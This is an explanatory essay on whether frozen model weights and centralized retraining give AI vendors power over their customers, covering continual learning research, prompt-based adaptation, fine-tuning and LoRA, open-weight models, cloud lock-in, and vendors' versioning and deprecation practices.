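# Centralized retraining and vendor power over deployed AI

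## What does the argument claim, and what is a frozen model?

Most people who use artificial intelligence today use a model that a firm, the vendor, trained and supplies, usually over the internet. The customer is whoever uses the model, whether a person, a public body, or a company that builds its own product on it. The vendor later replaces the model with a new version. Between versions, the model learns nothing lasting from its work, because its abilities depend on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which stay fixed until the vendor trains it again. A model whose weights do not change while it is in use is called a frozen model.

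Some people in the industry worry about the power that centralized retraining gives vendors. If only the vendor can change a model that customers have built their work around, a handful of firms decide how everyone else's tools will behave next year. This argument is somewhat persuasive. But vendors also have power over customers that has nothing to do with frozen weights, such as the ability to cut them off, and distinguishing the two kinds of power takes some care.

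### Weights, training and use

A language model is a neural network, a huge web of simple units with a number on each connection that sets how strongly one unit affects another. These numbers are the weights. They start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them until the network gives useful output. The usual method is gradient descent. The network makes a guess, the training program measures how wrong the guess was, and then it moves every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. With w for a weight, L for the error and η for a small step size:

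w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

The last term is how much the error changes when that weight changes. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, compares the process to a blindfolded hiker taking baby steps to find the bottom of a valley. Training takes enormous computing power and can last weeks or months. Before releasing a model, developers train it on a vast body of text, then adjust it, for instance with people's ratings of its answers, so that it behaves acceptably.

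Using the model is a different process from training it and takes much less computation. The computer runs the user's text x through the weights w to produce an answer, y = f(x, w). This step doesn't measure an error or change w. If a user tells a chatbot that it did a good job, its weights stay the same. The vendor may keep the remark and train on it later, but that produces a new version of the model.

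Chatbots seem to remember people even though their models are frozen, and they do it through x. Transformer gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which keeps chat information in a separate database and looks it up when needed, much as it would open an attached file. This kind of external memory can help a customer to some extent, and so can fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. But external memory leaves w unchanged, and fine-tuning is itself a kind of retraining. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, illustrates the drawback of freezing with a coding assistant that was trained in January and knows nothing of the software libraries released in March.

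A "frozen" model doesn't change while people are using it, but it can still be recent. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, mentions that Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, updates its Tab model several times a day. A developer can also make a new version without starting over, by continuing to train from the existing weights and mixing in some of the older data to protect what the model already knows. Transformer's article describes developers retraining a model on everything it already learned plus the new material, which is too strong, as a reader pointed out in a comment. The months that may pass between versions of a big general model therefore reflect cost, testing and the vendor's choice of timing.

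### Why learning on the job is hard

Frozen models lack continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release, without separate retraining by the developer. Some writers also count external memory as continual learning, but here the term means changes to the weights unless the text says otherwise. In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown, wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) write in *Language Models Need Sleep* that existing models cannot effectively move what they pick up in a conversation into their long-term weights.

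The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes as losing skill on old tasks when learning new ones. A network uses the same weights for many skills, so a step of gradient descent that improves one, such as French, can worsen others, such as tax law.

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem forgetting still is. Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that large pretrained models forget less, partly because the adjustments needed for different tasks interfere less with each other in wider networks. Its best evidence is that ordinary training takes a model through several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage erased the one before. This is strong evidence, but it shows that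 experts can manage forgetting over a few planned stages, and a model in daily use would face an endless series of unplanned ones. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), goes further and calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has also co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

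Developers choose and clean their training data, but the data from daily use is also unselected and often harder to learn from. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) describes the feedback from use as "sparse, noisy, sometimes adversarial". A customer who closes the window may have got what she wanted or given up, and the session record looks the same either way. Transformer notes that if every remark changed the weights, people with bad intentions could easily make the model racist.

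Even with forgetting under control, updating the weights often, or differently for each user, would be difficult in practice, according to the essay on the real problems of continual learning. One set of weights can now serve millions of people, but learning separately for each customer would mean storing and running at least some separate weights for each. Aubakirova and Bornstein add that keeping training separate from use is helpful. A vendor can test a fixed version, number it, and go back to it when something breaks, none of which is easy with a model that keeps changing. Customers' private information could also end up in the weights, where it is far harder to filter out than in a database. A vendor with no interest in power over anyone would still have these reasons to freeze a model.

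Researchers are, however, developing ways for models to retain what they learn during use. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Behrouz and Mirrokni presented on Google's research blog in October 2026. The model periodically stops taking input and enters an offline phase, which they call sleep. It first copies what it picked up during use into previously dormant parameters, so that new facts do not overwrite old ones, and then trains on examples it has generated itself. In one experiment the model learned to translate into languages it had never seen, one after another, with almost no loss on the earlier ones. Google had not put the method into a product.

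The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint in which researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities let an open model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly, with the training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions reported under that protocol, and three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication. Each session also started from the original weights, so the experiment did not produce the cumulative gains that continual learning aims for.

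### The argument in steps

No single writer seems to have set out the full argument. The version below is a reconstruction from parts that various people have stated, with the missing steps filled in.

1. The weights of a model in use are fixed.
2. The customer's work keeps changing.
3. Some of the adaptation this calls for needs retraining; better instructions and notes will not do it.
4. Few firms can retrain the best models.
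5. Those firms therefore control what changes in the model, and when.
6. Customers cannot easily leave for another vendor.
7. One update reaches every customer.
8. So power concentrates in the few firms that can retrain.

The general-purpose models on sale do have fixed weights, and nobody doubts that work changes. The claim that some adaptation needs retraining is more open to dispute. Aubakirova and Bornstein argue that some knowledge can't be put into words, such as the visual texture that distinguishes a tumor from a harmless artifact in a medical scan, and that no instruction, however long, can give it to a model that lacks it. Yet they also grant that supplying a frozen model with the right text works very well, and that there is a serious case that this approach will keep winning. The argument therefore fails for a customer whose needs fit into text, because that customer's model can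 adapt without retraining.

The scarcity of firms able to retrain the best models is widely assumed and poorly measured. Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere who now runs a startup called Adaption Labs, estimates that probably under five thousand people know how to train frontier models at scale (Hooker (2026), in *Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, a conference talk). *Adaption AutoScientist*, the launch text for her company's own product, posted by Austin, gives a figure of fewer than a thousand. Neither gives a source, and the fivefold gap suggests that both are guesses. The claim of scarcity also covers only the best models. Much smaller firms can retrain models with open weights, meaning weights that anyone may download. One such firm, Trajectory, has 18 employees and a platform that retrains open models on feedback from customers' work, according to Inc. Russia.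 Whether this reduces the big vendors' power depends on how often an open model is good enough for the task.

If we grant the scarcity and the need for retraining, the vendor's control over what changes follows more or less by definition. The claim that customers cannot easily leave does not follow from the earlier steps, so it needs its own evidence, which may have little to do with weights. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, attributes the deeper lock-in to the working state, memory and software environment that vendors hold for their customers. A vendor could hold all of these even if its model learned every day.

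Hosting is also much of the reason a single update reaches so many customers. When many customers use one copy of a model running on the vendor's computers, any change to that copy affects all of them, whether it is made by retraining or in some other way.

### Who makes the argument, and what they sell

Hooker comes closest to stating the middle of the argument. In her 2026 talk, she said that a handful of frontier labs have been able to build the technology everyone uses, and that because research moved from universities into industry, "we ship the same model to everyone". She thinks this is unfair, and also wasteful because easy questions get the same effort as hard ones.

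Hooker's company, Adaption Labs, sells the remedy and has raised $50 million, Kahn reports, to build systems that adapt to their users. In BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*, she promised to change how people and companies "shape and own AI". Her commercial interest doesn't make her wrong, but two details of her position fit the argument badly. One method her company is exploring leaves the model's core weights untouched and changes its behavior when it answers, for example by choosing among small add-on models. If that works well enough, customers can get much of what they want from a frozen model. She also holds that the big labs' advantage in computing power is shrinking, because later stages of training now bring better returns than sheer size and don't require hoarding chips. Her complaint is about who gets to customize a model, and frozen weights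 are only part of it.

Will Brown of Prime Intellect went further in June 2026, claiming that Anthropic hopes continual learning is never solved. This is a claim about what people at another company privately want, and Brown has a stake in it. Inc. Russia lists Prime Intellect among Trajectory's competitors in helping customers train their own models, a business that gains if customers come to think the big vendors prefer static models. If anything, public statements from people at Anthropic point the other way. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said continual learning may prove less difficult than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. A company could still dread a solution it expects. But the argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, because if freezing models gives vendors power, it does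 so whether or not they want it.

Some supporters of the conclusion that power is concentrating never mention frozen weights. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) warns that an institution that controls access to the frontier can come to see itself as the governor of the technology. His concern is about who gets access, and it would apply equally if deployed models learned.

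### Three kinds of control

Using a model can be written as y = f(x, w), and a vendor can change what a customer gets in three ways. It can change the weights, w. It can stop running f for that customer. Or it can change x, the text that reaches the model, without changing f or w.

Update control is the power over w, meaning the power to decide what the next version does, when it arrives and when the old one is withdrawn. Hooker complains in Kahn's article that carefully written instructions often stop working when the vendor releases a new version, so customers have to rewrite them.

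Access control is the power to cut a customer off, whether or not the model changes. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, which had just bought Cursor, that it intended to end the contract under which Cursor offered OpenAI's models. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, explaining that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI did not carry out the plan, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, by then called Grok Build, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

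OpenAI also made the other kind of threat in the same dispute. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that it had warned it would supply Cursor with no new models. That could have hurt Cursor even if it kept every model it had, because a frozen model falls behind when only competitors get the next version. Losing its existing models would have hurt Cursor whether or not they were frozen.

Instruction control is the power to change how a hosted model behaves through hidden instructions, filters or routing, without retraining it. A vendor that hosts a model can insert its own text before the customer's. If it adds a line telling the model to recommend the vendor's own products, every answer may change the same day, even though the weights stay the same. Such instructions can have a large effect. Aubakirova and Bornstein cite Cursor's experience with coding agents that ran on fixed weights,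 where the wording of the instructions mattered more than the choice of model.

Of these powers, only control over updates depends on models being frozen. Even if models learned after deployment, a vendor would keep some of that control, because it could still replace a learning model with a new one. To cut off a customer, a vendor needs only a contract that allows it and a way to shut off access, and to insert hidden instructions, it needs only to host the model. A case in which a vendor pressures customers by either of these means may therefore be good evidence that vendors are powerful, but it isn't evidence that freezing models gave them that power.

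### The comparison that matters

The argument succeeds only if vendors hold more power over their customers than they would if the same models could learn, so showing that they hold a lot is not enough. The test is to imagine that the weights change with use while the vendor, the quality of the model, the hosting and the contract stay the same. If the vendor's power falls, freezing was adding to it. If it stays about the same, the power comes from something else. It might also rise, which would mean that freezing was protecting customers.

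Wilf-Townsend comes closest to making this comparison. He expects that learning in use would move some control from the labs, which know a great deal about their models, to users, who know much less. His subject is legal liability, so he means control over whether a model does harm, not bargaining power. But it is the right kind of comparison, and on his account freezing a model does keep some control with the vendor. He leaves open whether the learned weights would be stored on the vendor's computers or the customer's, and a good deal depends on the answer.

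People who write about continual learning picture both. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of Engram imagine a world in which everyone has their own model that is always training. Their startup works on continual learning, and they would profit from that world. If Google's sleep method ever ships, Search Engine Journal expects models whose knowledge changes on a cycle that nobody outside Google can see. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also expects continual learning to strengthen vendors. People also disagree about whether customers would need open weights to benefit from it.

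Nobody yet sells a general-purpose model that updates its weights from everyday use, so we have to rely on reasoning and partial analogies for that side of the comparison. The comparison can still help separate cases where freezing matters from cases where it doesn't. OpenAI's notice to Cursor would have been much the same if the models had been learning every day, so the threatened shutoff isn't evidence about the effects of freezing. The threat to withhold new models might have mattered less if Cursor's copies could have kept improving without OpenAI's help.

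## How far can customers adapt a frozen model themselves?

Customers can teach a frozen model a good deal without the vendor's help. How much they can teach it depends mainly on whether they can put the lesson into words and, if they can't, on whether anyone will let them train a suitable model. The more easily customers can teach a model themselves, the less it matters who decides what goes into the next version.

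A hypothetical home insurer wants a model to learn both its claims rules and the skill of its best adjusters. The rules cover a burst pipe but not slow seepage, cut the payout on roofs more than twenty years old, and send every claim above €10,000 to a human adjuster. They change a few times a year. The best adjusters can often tell from a photograph that a leak is older than the claimant says, though they would struggle to explain how.

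### Putting the rules in the prompt

The easiest method is to paste the rules into the model's input. In y = f(x, w), the insurer changes x and leaves w alone. Anyone with access to the model can do this. If the roof rule changes on Monday morning, someone edits a line and the model can apply the new rule that afternoon.

The full rulebook, with its annexes and past rulings, may be too long to send with every claim. The usual solution is retrieval, in which a program cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. When a claim arrives, the program does the same to the claim, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the prompt. For a leaking roof, the model would get the clauses on roofs and seepage. If the search misses the clause that matters, the model has to decide without it.

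Long prompts also use a lot of computer memory. A language model stores intermediate results for all the text it is reading, and this store grows in proportion to the length of the text. It can soon take up more memory than the model's weights, according to Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026). Baseten sells services for running specialized models, so it gains if customers give up on long prompts, but the growth in memory use is real.

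A prompt can include rules, facts, preferred formats and worked examples. It probably can't convey the adjusters' ability to spot old leaks, if Aubakirova and Bornstein are right that some knowledge is hard to put into words. When the insurer changes models, it can reuse the rulebook at no cost. The careful phrasing around the rulebook is less likely to keep working, as Hooker's complaint about instructions that stop working suggests, so the insurer would have to retest its prompts.

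### Letting the model keep notes

An insurer could also have the model write down what it learns. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this can replace changing the weights for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, which go into every later prompt, and a longer record, saved as a file it can open when needed. A memory might be that a certain builder's estimates already include tax, and a longer record might explain how the insurer settled a disputed hailstorm claim.

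The essay offers a rough calculation of how long such a system could run before the memories fill the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a window of 1,000,000 tokens, 500,000 of them reserved for the task in hand, and ten tasks a day that each add 1,000 tokens of memories:

days until full = (1,000,000 − 500,000) ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50

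By then, the vendor is expected to have a new model with a longer window that can also compress the old notes. These numbers are invented to show how much room there is, and they suit a single worker better than a whole department. An insurer that settles 1,000 claims a day, with the same number of memories for each, would fill the space in half a day. It would have to put nearly everything into the longer files, and the model would then depend on finding the right file.

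The author admits that models don't do this very well yet. To write a useful note, a model has to work out which things it knows only from today's work, and then guess how a fresh copy of itself will read them. Some models also bring up old notes when they are irrelevant, and the author has seen Kimi K2.5 do this. The author proposes more training, in which one copy of the model does a task and writes notes, other copies use those notes on further tasks, and the reward depends on how well they all do, with a penalty for length. The author has not tried this. Even if it works, only whoever holds the weights can do the training, so a customer using a closed model would have to wait for the vendor to provide a model that writes better notes.

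A related idea has some experimental support. A reader's comment under the essay summarizes a paper on recursive language models, which store a long text outside the prompt, search it with short programs and call themselves on pieces of it. According to the comment, this greatly improved results on tasks with long texts. GPT-5's median cost stayed about the same but its runs took several times as long, and a Qwen coding model became slower and more expensive. These were research tests, so it's hard to know how much an insurer would gain on its own files.

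A customer who holds the files can pass plain-text notes to any later model, including a competitor's, but the notes don't make the model more capable. According to the essay, real gains in intelligence still come only with the next generation, which for a closed model must come from the vendor. So notes could help our insurer remember thousands of odd cases, but would do little for a model that can't recognize what the adjuster sees in the photograph.

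### Fine-tuning on the vendor's computers

A customer can change the weights of a closed model only if the vendor offers fine-tuning. In the basic version, the customer supplies examples of inputs with the right outputs, and the vendor trains a copy of the model on them. The insurer would collect old claims with the correct decisions, hold some back for testing, and upload the rest. After training, it would compare the tuned model with the original on the held-back claims. Training takes minutes or hours, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. The minimum is ten examples, and OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100. If 50 good examples make no difference, it advises customers to rethink the task before adding more. The customer gets a name for calling the tuned model, but the weights stay on OpenAI's servers.

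OpenAI recommends this method for classification, nuanced translation, fixed output formats and cases where a model keeps failing to follow instructions. It is well suited to sorting claims into "pay", "refuse" and "ask an adjuster", but poorly suited to teaching the model the rulebook, because each new rule would require another round of training, whereas editing the prompt takes a minute.

Another version trains on scores instead of example answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the customer writes a grader, a program or set of criteria for scoring answers. The model produces several answers to each question, the grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. The insurer's grader could compare each proposed payout with the sum an adjuster finally approved. This looks like the insurer's best chance of capturing its adjusters'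 judgment, because it needs only a record of their decisions, not an explanation of them. OpenAI offered the method only on o4-mini.

OpenAI's announcement *Fine-tuning updates* reports that Accordance, an early user of reinforcement fine-tuning, saw a 40% increase in performance on its tax and accounting tasks. It doesn't explain what Accordance measured. If the original model got half the answers right, a 40% increase could mean 70% or 90%, depending on whether it is relative or in percentage points. We also don't know how well the original model would have done with a well-written prompt. Baseten claims that repeated fine-tuning for narrow tasks is "essentially solved", but gives no measurements. OpenAI and Baseten were both selling the service they praised. I would not put much weight on either claim until someone compares prompts, notes and fine-tuning on the same company's work.

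The vendor decides whether customers can fine-tune its models, and OpenAI is withdrawing that option. On 7 May 2026, it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it. On 2 July, it did the same to those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice. The service was already behind, since its basic version covered only the GPT-4.1 family while OpenAI was steering customers of its older models toward GPT-6. OpenAI will shut down the main GPT-4.1 model on 14 January 2027, along with customers' tuned versions of it.

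Anthropic's Claude models have been harder still to tune. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Amazon Bedrock as the only fully managed service where customers could fine-tune a Claude model, and the model on offer was Anthropic's smallest. It was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* in mid-2026. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS classed it as "Legacy", a status that rules out new fine-tuning jobs, in most regions in March 2026 and withdrew it there in September. By the end of that month, Meta's Llama models on the list had all become Legacy or been withdrawn too, leaving only Amazon's own among the listed models that write text.

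Google is moving in the other direction. Google Cloud fully released fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, including further training of models that customers have already tuned, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). It also offers reinforcement fine-tuning in preview. But customers had to wait. In April, a developer with a working service built on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked on Google's forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, what to do, since Google planned to shut that model down in June and no Gemini 3 model could yet be tuned. Microsoft was still listing OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families for fine-tuning in May 2026, along with several open models.

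Vendors let customers change some weights, but mostly in smaller or older models, and only for as long as the vendor chooses. This is good evidence for the argument about retraining as it applies to closed models. Even if the insurer chooses the examples and does all the testing, it may have no model that the vendor will let it train.

The customer keeps its examples and tests, which it can use on another model, but some of its experience is harder to transfer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a team's growing familiarity with one model's quirks as a separate cause of lock-in.

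### Fine-tuning weights the customer holds

An insurer that downloads an open model can fine-tune it without a vendor's service. It can adjust every weight by gradient descent, as the original developer did, but for a large model this takes a lot of expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

Part of a language model is a series of large tables of weights. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns, and call the numbers that enter it h. The table turns h into Wh. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is a table of corrections just as big as W. LoRA rests on the bet that a useful ΔW has a simple pattern, so that two thin tables multiplied together can stand in for it:

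ΔW = BA

output = Wh + BAh

Here B has d rows and only r columns, while A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number such as 8. The insurer's engineers would go through these steps:

1. They freeze W, fill A with small random numbers and fill B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly as before.
2. They give the model an old claim and measure how far its decision is from the right one.
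3. Gradient descent adjusts A and B to reduce the error, and leaves W as it was.
4. After many claims, they save A and B in a small file, called an adapter.
5. When a new claim comes in, they run the model with the adapter loaded.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. With r = 8, A and B together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The insurer can keep one adapter for houses and another for cars, both running on the same base model. This also weakens the objection that separate weights for every customer would cost too much to store. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* explains that LoRA is cheaper and needs less data than full fine-tuning, but that full fine-tuning can reach higher quality because it adjusts all the weights.

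Few insurers could train a language model from scratch, but many more could adapt an existing one by hiring a few engineers or paying a firm such as Trajectory. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup, also sells a training service called Tinker that runs entirely on open weights (Hugging Face, 2026). Hugging Face runs the main site where developers publish open models. It reports that more than 30% of Fortune 500 companies have verified accounts there, though an account doesn't prove that a company has trained anything.

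Baseten uses insurance claims as its example of work that suits this approach. It argues that a model that handles only claims can change freely because it has few other skills to forget, and the company can retrain it if the claims change. Baseten contrasts this with a model that does an employee's whole job. Nobody can list all of an employee's tasks in advance, and an employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it from then on, whereas a claims model sees thousands of similar cases. I find this persuasive up to a point, but the specialist is still built on a general model and needs that model's general ability to understand an angry letter about a flooded kitchen. Being able to improve the specialist at claims doesn't enable the insurer to build the next general model.

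An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. BA is a set of corrections to one particular W, so the same corrections are meaningless in a model with different weights, even if the tables are the same size. If the base model changed, the insurer would have to train a new adapter on its saved claims and test it. This is a nuisance, but the insurer can at least decide when to do it.

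### How good are open models, and who uses them?

All this helps only if the open model is good enough. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That lag is probably fine for sorting water-damage claims, but it might not be for a firm competing to sell the best coding assistant, since its customers can switch to whoever has the newest model. So a vendor's exclusive ability to retrain the best models should give it the most power over customers who need those models.

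People publish many adapted models. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Google's models had 82,506. Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000 derivatives and over 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026). Neither derivative count measures how many businesses have adapted a model to their own work. A derivative may be just a compressed copy that runs on cheaper hardware. The third-largest source of derivatives in the report, a community account called Unsloth, publishes compressed copies and versions ready for others to fine-tune. The counts also miss some of the cases that matter most here, because a company that trains a model on confidential claims has good reason not to publish it.

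Traffic is a better sign of real use. Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to many models, says that open models handle 29% of its traffic (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). Developers who use a gateway have already set themselves up to switch models, so the share among all customers may well be lower. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Nolan that he sees companies moving to open models, partly to save money. A customer that runs an open model unchanged because of its price hasn't adapted it, but could start to.

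Customers who use open models still depend on someone deciding to publish the next one. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, but in 2026 it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and a paid interface, without downloadable weights, as Xu and colleagues recount. Developers who had planned on a Llama of that quality had to look elsewhere. Most of the strongest other suppliers are Chinese, though Thinking Machines Lab released an open model, Inkling, in July 2026. On 24 July a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organizations published a letter arguing that open weights help customers avoid lock-in and keep control of the knowledge they build up. Some of the signatories had a commercial interest in this argument, because cloud companies earn money by running open models, but it is correct, at least for models already published.

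Meta can't delete Llama weights stored on an insurer's own computers. If Meta changed the license for later models or stopped making them, the insurer could still run and train its old copy. This applies only to customers who have the files. Those who used Llama through AWS had to plan around AWS's retirement dates, even though the weights were public. They could, however, download the same model and run it somewhere else, which nobody could do with Claude 3 Haiku. After a few years without a successor, a downloaded model might be well tuned to the insurer's claims but poor at everything else.

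### Owning the learning loop

In a post on 14 June 2026, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, urged every company to build a "learning loop" on top of whatever models it uses. The loop includes private tests of whether a model is getting better at the company's own work, internal training on company data, and a searchable store of what the company knows, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"*. For Nadella, the real test is whether the company can replace the base model without losing the knowledge it has built on top. Our insurer could keep using its rulebook and notes with a new model. Its adapter would not carry over, but the insurer could train another using the same claims and tests.

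In July, Nadella also complained, according to Nolan, that companies using closed models give up know-how as well as money, because their prompts and corrections reveal what they know. OpenAI made such a trade explicit in its announcement about Accordance, offering half-price fine-tuning to customers who shared their training data, which it said could help improve its future models. Nadella also objects that AI labs train freely on the open internet while restricting what companies may learn from the labs' models. Such a restriction would affect the insurer if it wanted to use a closed model's best answers to train an open replacement.

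The Decoder and Nolan both point out that Microsoft sells the cloud services on which a company would build such a loop. Javaid Sofi, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, develops this into a fuller objection. When customers use two products together, the seller of one gains if the other becomes cheaper. Microsoft once licensed its operating system to every computer maker that wanted it. The makers undercut each other on price, and much of the profit went to Microsoft. In Sofi's view, models are now in the position of those computers. If customers can easily swap models, the vendors lose pricing power, and profit shifts to the companies that provide the computing and the tools.

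These companies are also few. Amazon has about 28% of the cloud market by Sofi's figures, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%. A company that builds its data stores, training systems and agents in one cloud ties them to that provider's tools, and may have to rebuild them and retrain staff if it leaves. Britain's competition regulator studied the question for two years and concluded that technical barriers, software licensing and fees for moving data out all lock customers in. Sofi still thinks Nadella's advice is worth taking, but thinks companies should apply it to clouds too, by limiting their use of services that only one provider offers and using a second provider where practical.

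Sofi is right that owning the loop moves some of the dependence instead of ending it. But a cloud provider that only rents out computers has less power over the model than a vendor that controls the weights. It can raise its prices or make leaving expensive, even for a company whose models learn every day, but it can't decide how the next version of the insurer's own claims model will treat seepage. The difference is smaller when one company provides both the model and the cloud, as Google does with Gemini.

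The European Union's Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers move and to remove technical and contractual obstacles to switching, Sofi writes, and from January 2027 they may no longer charge for taking data out. This should make it cheaper for a European insurer to move its claims records, notes and tests to another provider. But if it had tuned Gemini on Google's servers, those files wouldn't give it a working copy of the tuned model anywhere else. With an open model and its own adapter, it could move the whole system to another cloud, or buy a few servers and run it in its own building.

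## Who decides when a model changes or is retired?

When a customer rents a model over the internet, the vendor decides when to release a new version and when to shut down the old one. Until the shutdown, the customer can usually stay on one version, which protects it quite well from changes for a year or so.

### Names, versions and routing

A program that uses a hosted model names the model in every request, and the name determines which weights produce the answer. Vendors give most versions a dated name. OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07, for example, is GPT-5 as it stood on 7 August 2025. Some undated names, such as Anthropic's claude-opus-4-5, are short names for a single version. Others, often ending in "latest", point to whichever version the vendor considers current, so the weights behind them can change suddenly.

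Version pinning means choosing a dated version of a model and staying on it. If the home insurer tests a pinned version on a thousand old claims in March, it can count on the same weights in April. People who use a chatbot app can choose only from what the vendor puts in the menu, so they had little protection when OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

A pin is also less useful when one name covers several models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them based on factors such as how hard the question looks. OpenAI can adjust the router without changing either model's weights. This is instruction control, and users notice it. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases Reddit complaints, including one from a GPT-5.1 user who chose a model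 and felt that the app ignored the choice.

An undated model name stops working when the model behind it is shut down. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the undated name gpt-5-mini would keep working after OpenAI shut down the dated version, and whether switching to the undated name was a safe way to migrate. It wasn't, because OpenAI lists the same shutdown date for both names.

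### Notice and shutdown

When a vendor announces that it will retire a model, it calls the model "deprecated". Customers can keep using it until the shutdown date, after which their requests fail. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, but warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It also lists a date for each active model before which the company does not expect to retire it, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest possible shutdown dates and promises "advance notice" of the exact date, but sets no minimum.

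| Model | Release | Notice given | Shutdown | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 | 182 days |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 61 days |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 days |
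| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | Not listed | 1 Jun 2026 | Unknown |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 Nov 2025 | Not listed | 9 Mar 2026 | Unknown |

The release dates for OpenAI and Anthropic models come from the models' full names and can differ slightly from the day of release. Most of these models last between 12 and 21 months, but Google withdrew the Gemini 3 Pro preview after less than four months.

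GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o got three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy seems to promise six. OpenAI gives no reason for either exception. A notice period on a documentation page is evidently weaker than one in a signed contract. Google's dates can also move in the customer's favor. It postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, according to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how software projects respond to retirements.

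Customers who reach a model through another company may face different retirement dates. Amazon sets its own schedule for Claude models on its Bedrock service, and Google does the same for the Claude models it manages. Other companies pass the deadline on to their own customers. Make, which sells tools for automating office work, told users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows built on Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Those users had to replace the model even if they had never bought it from Anthropic directly.

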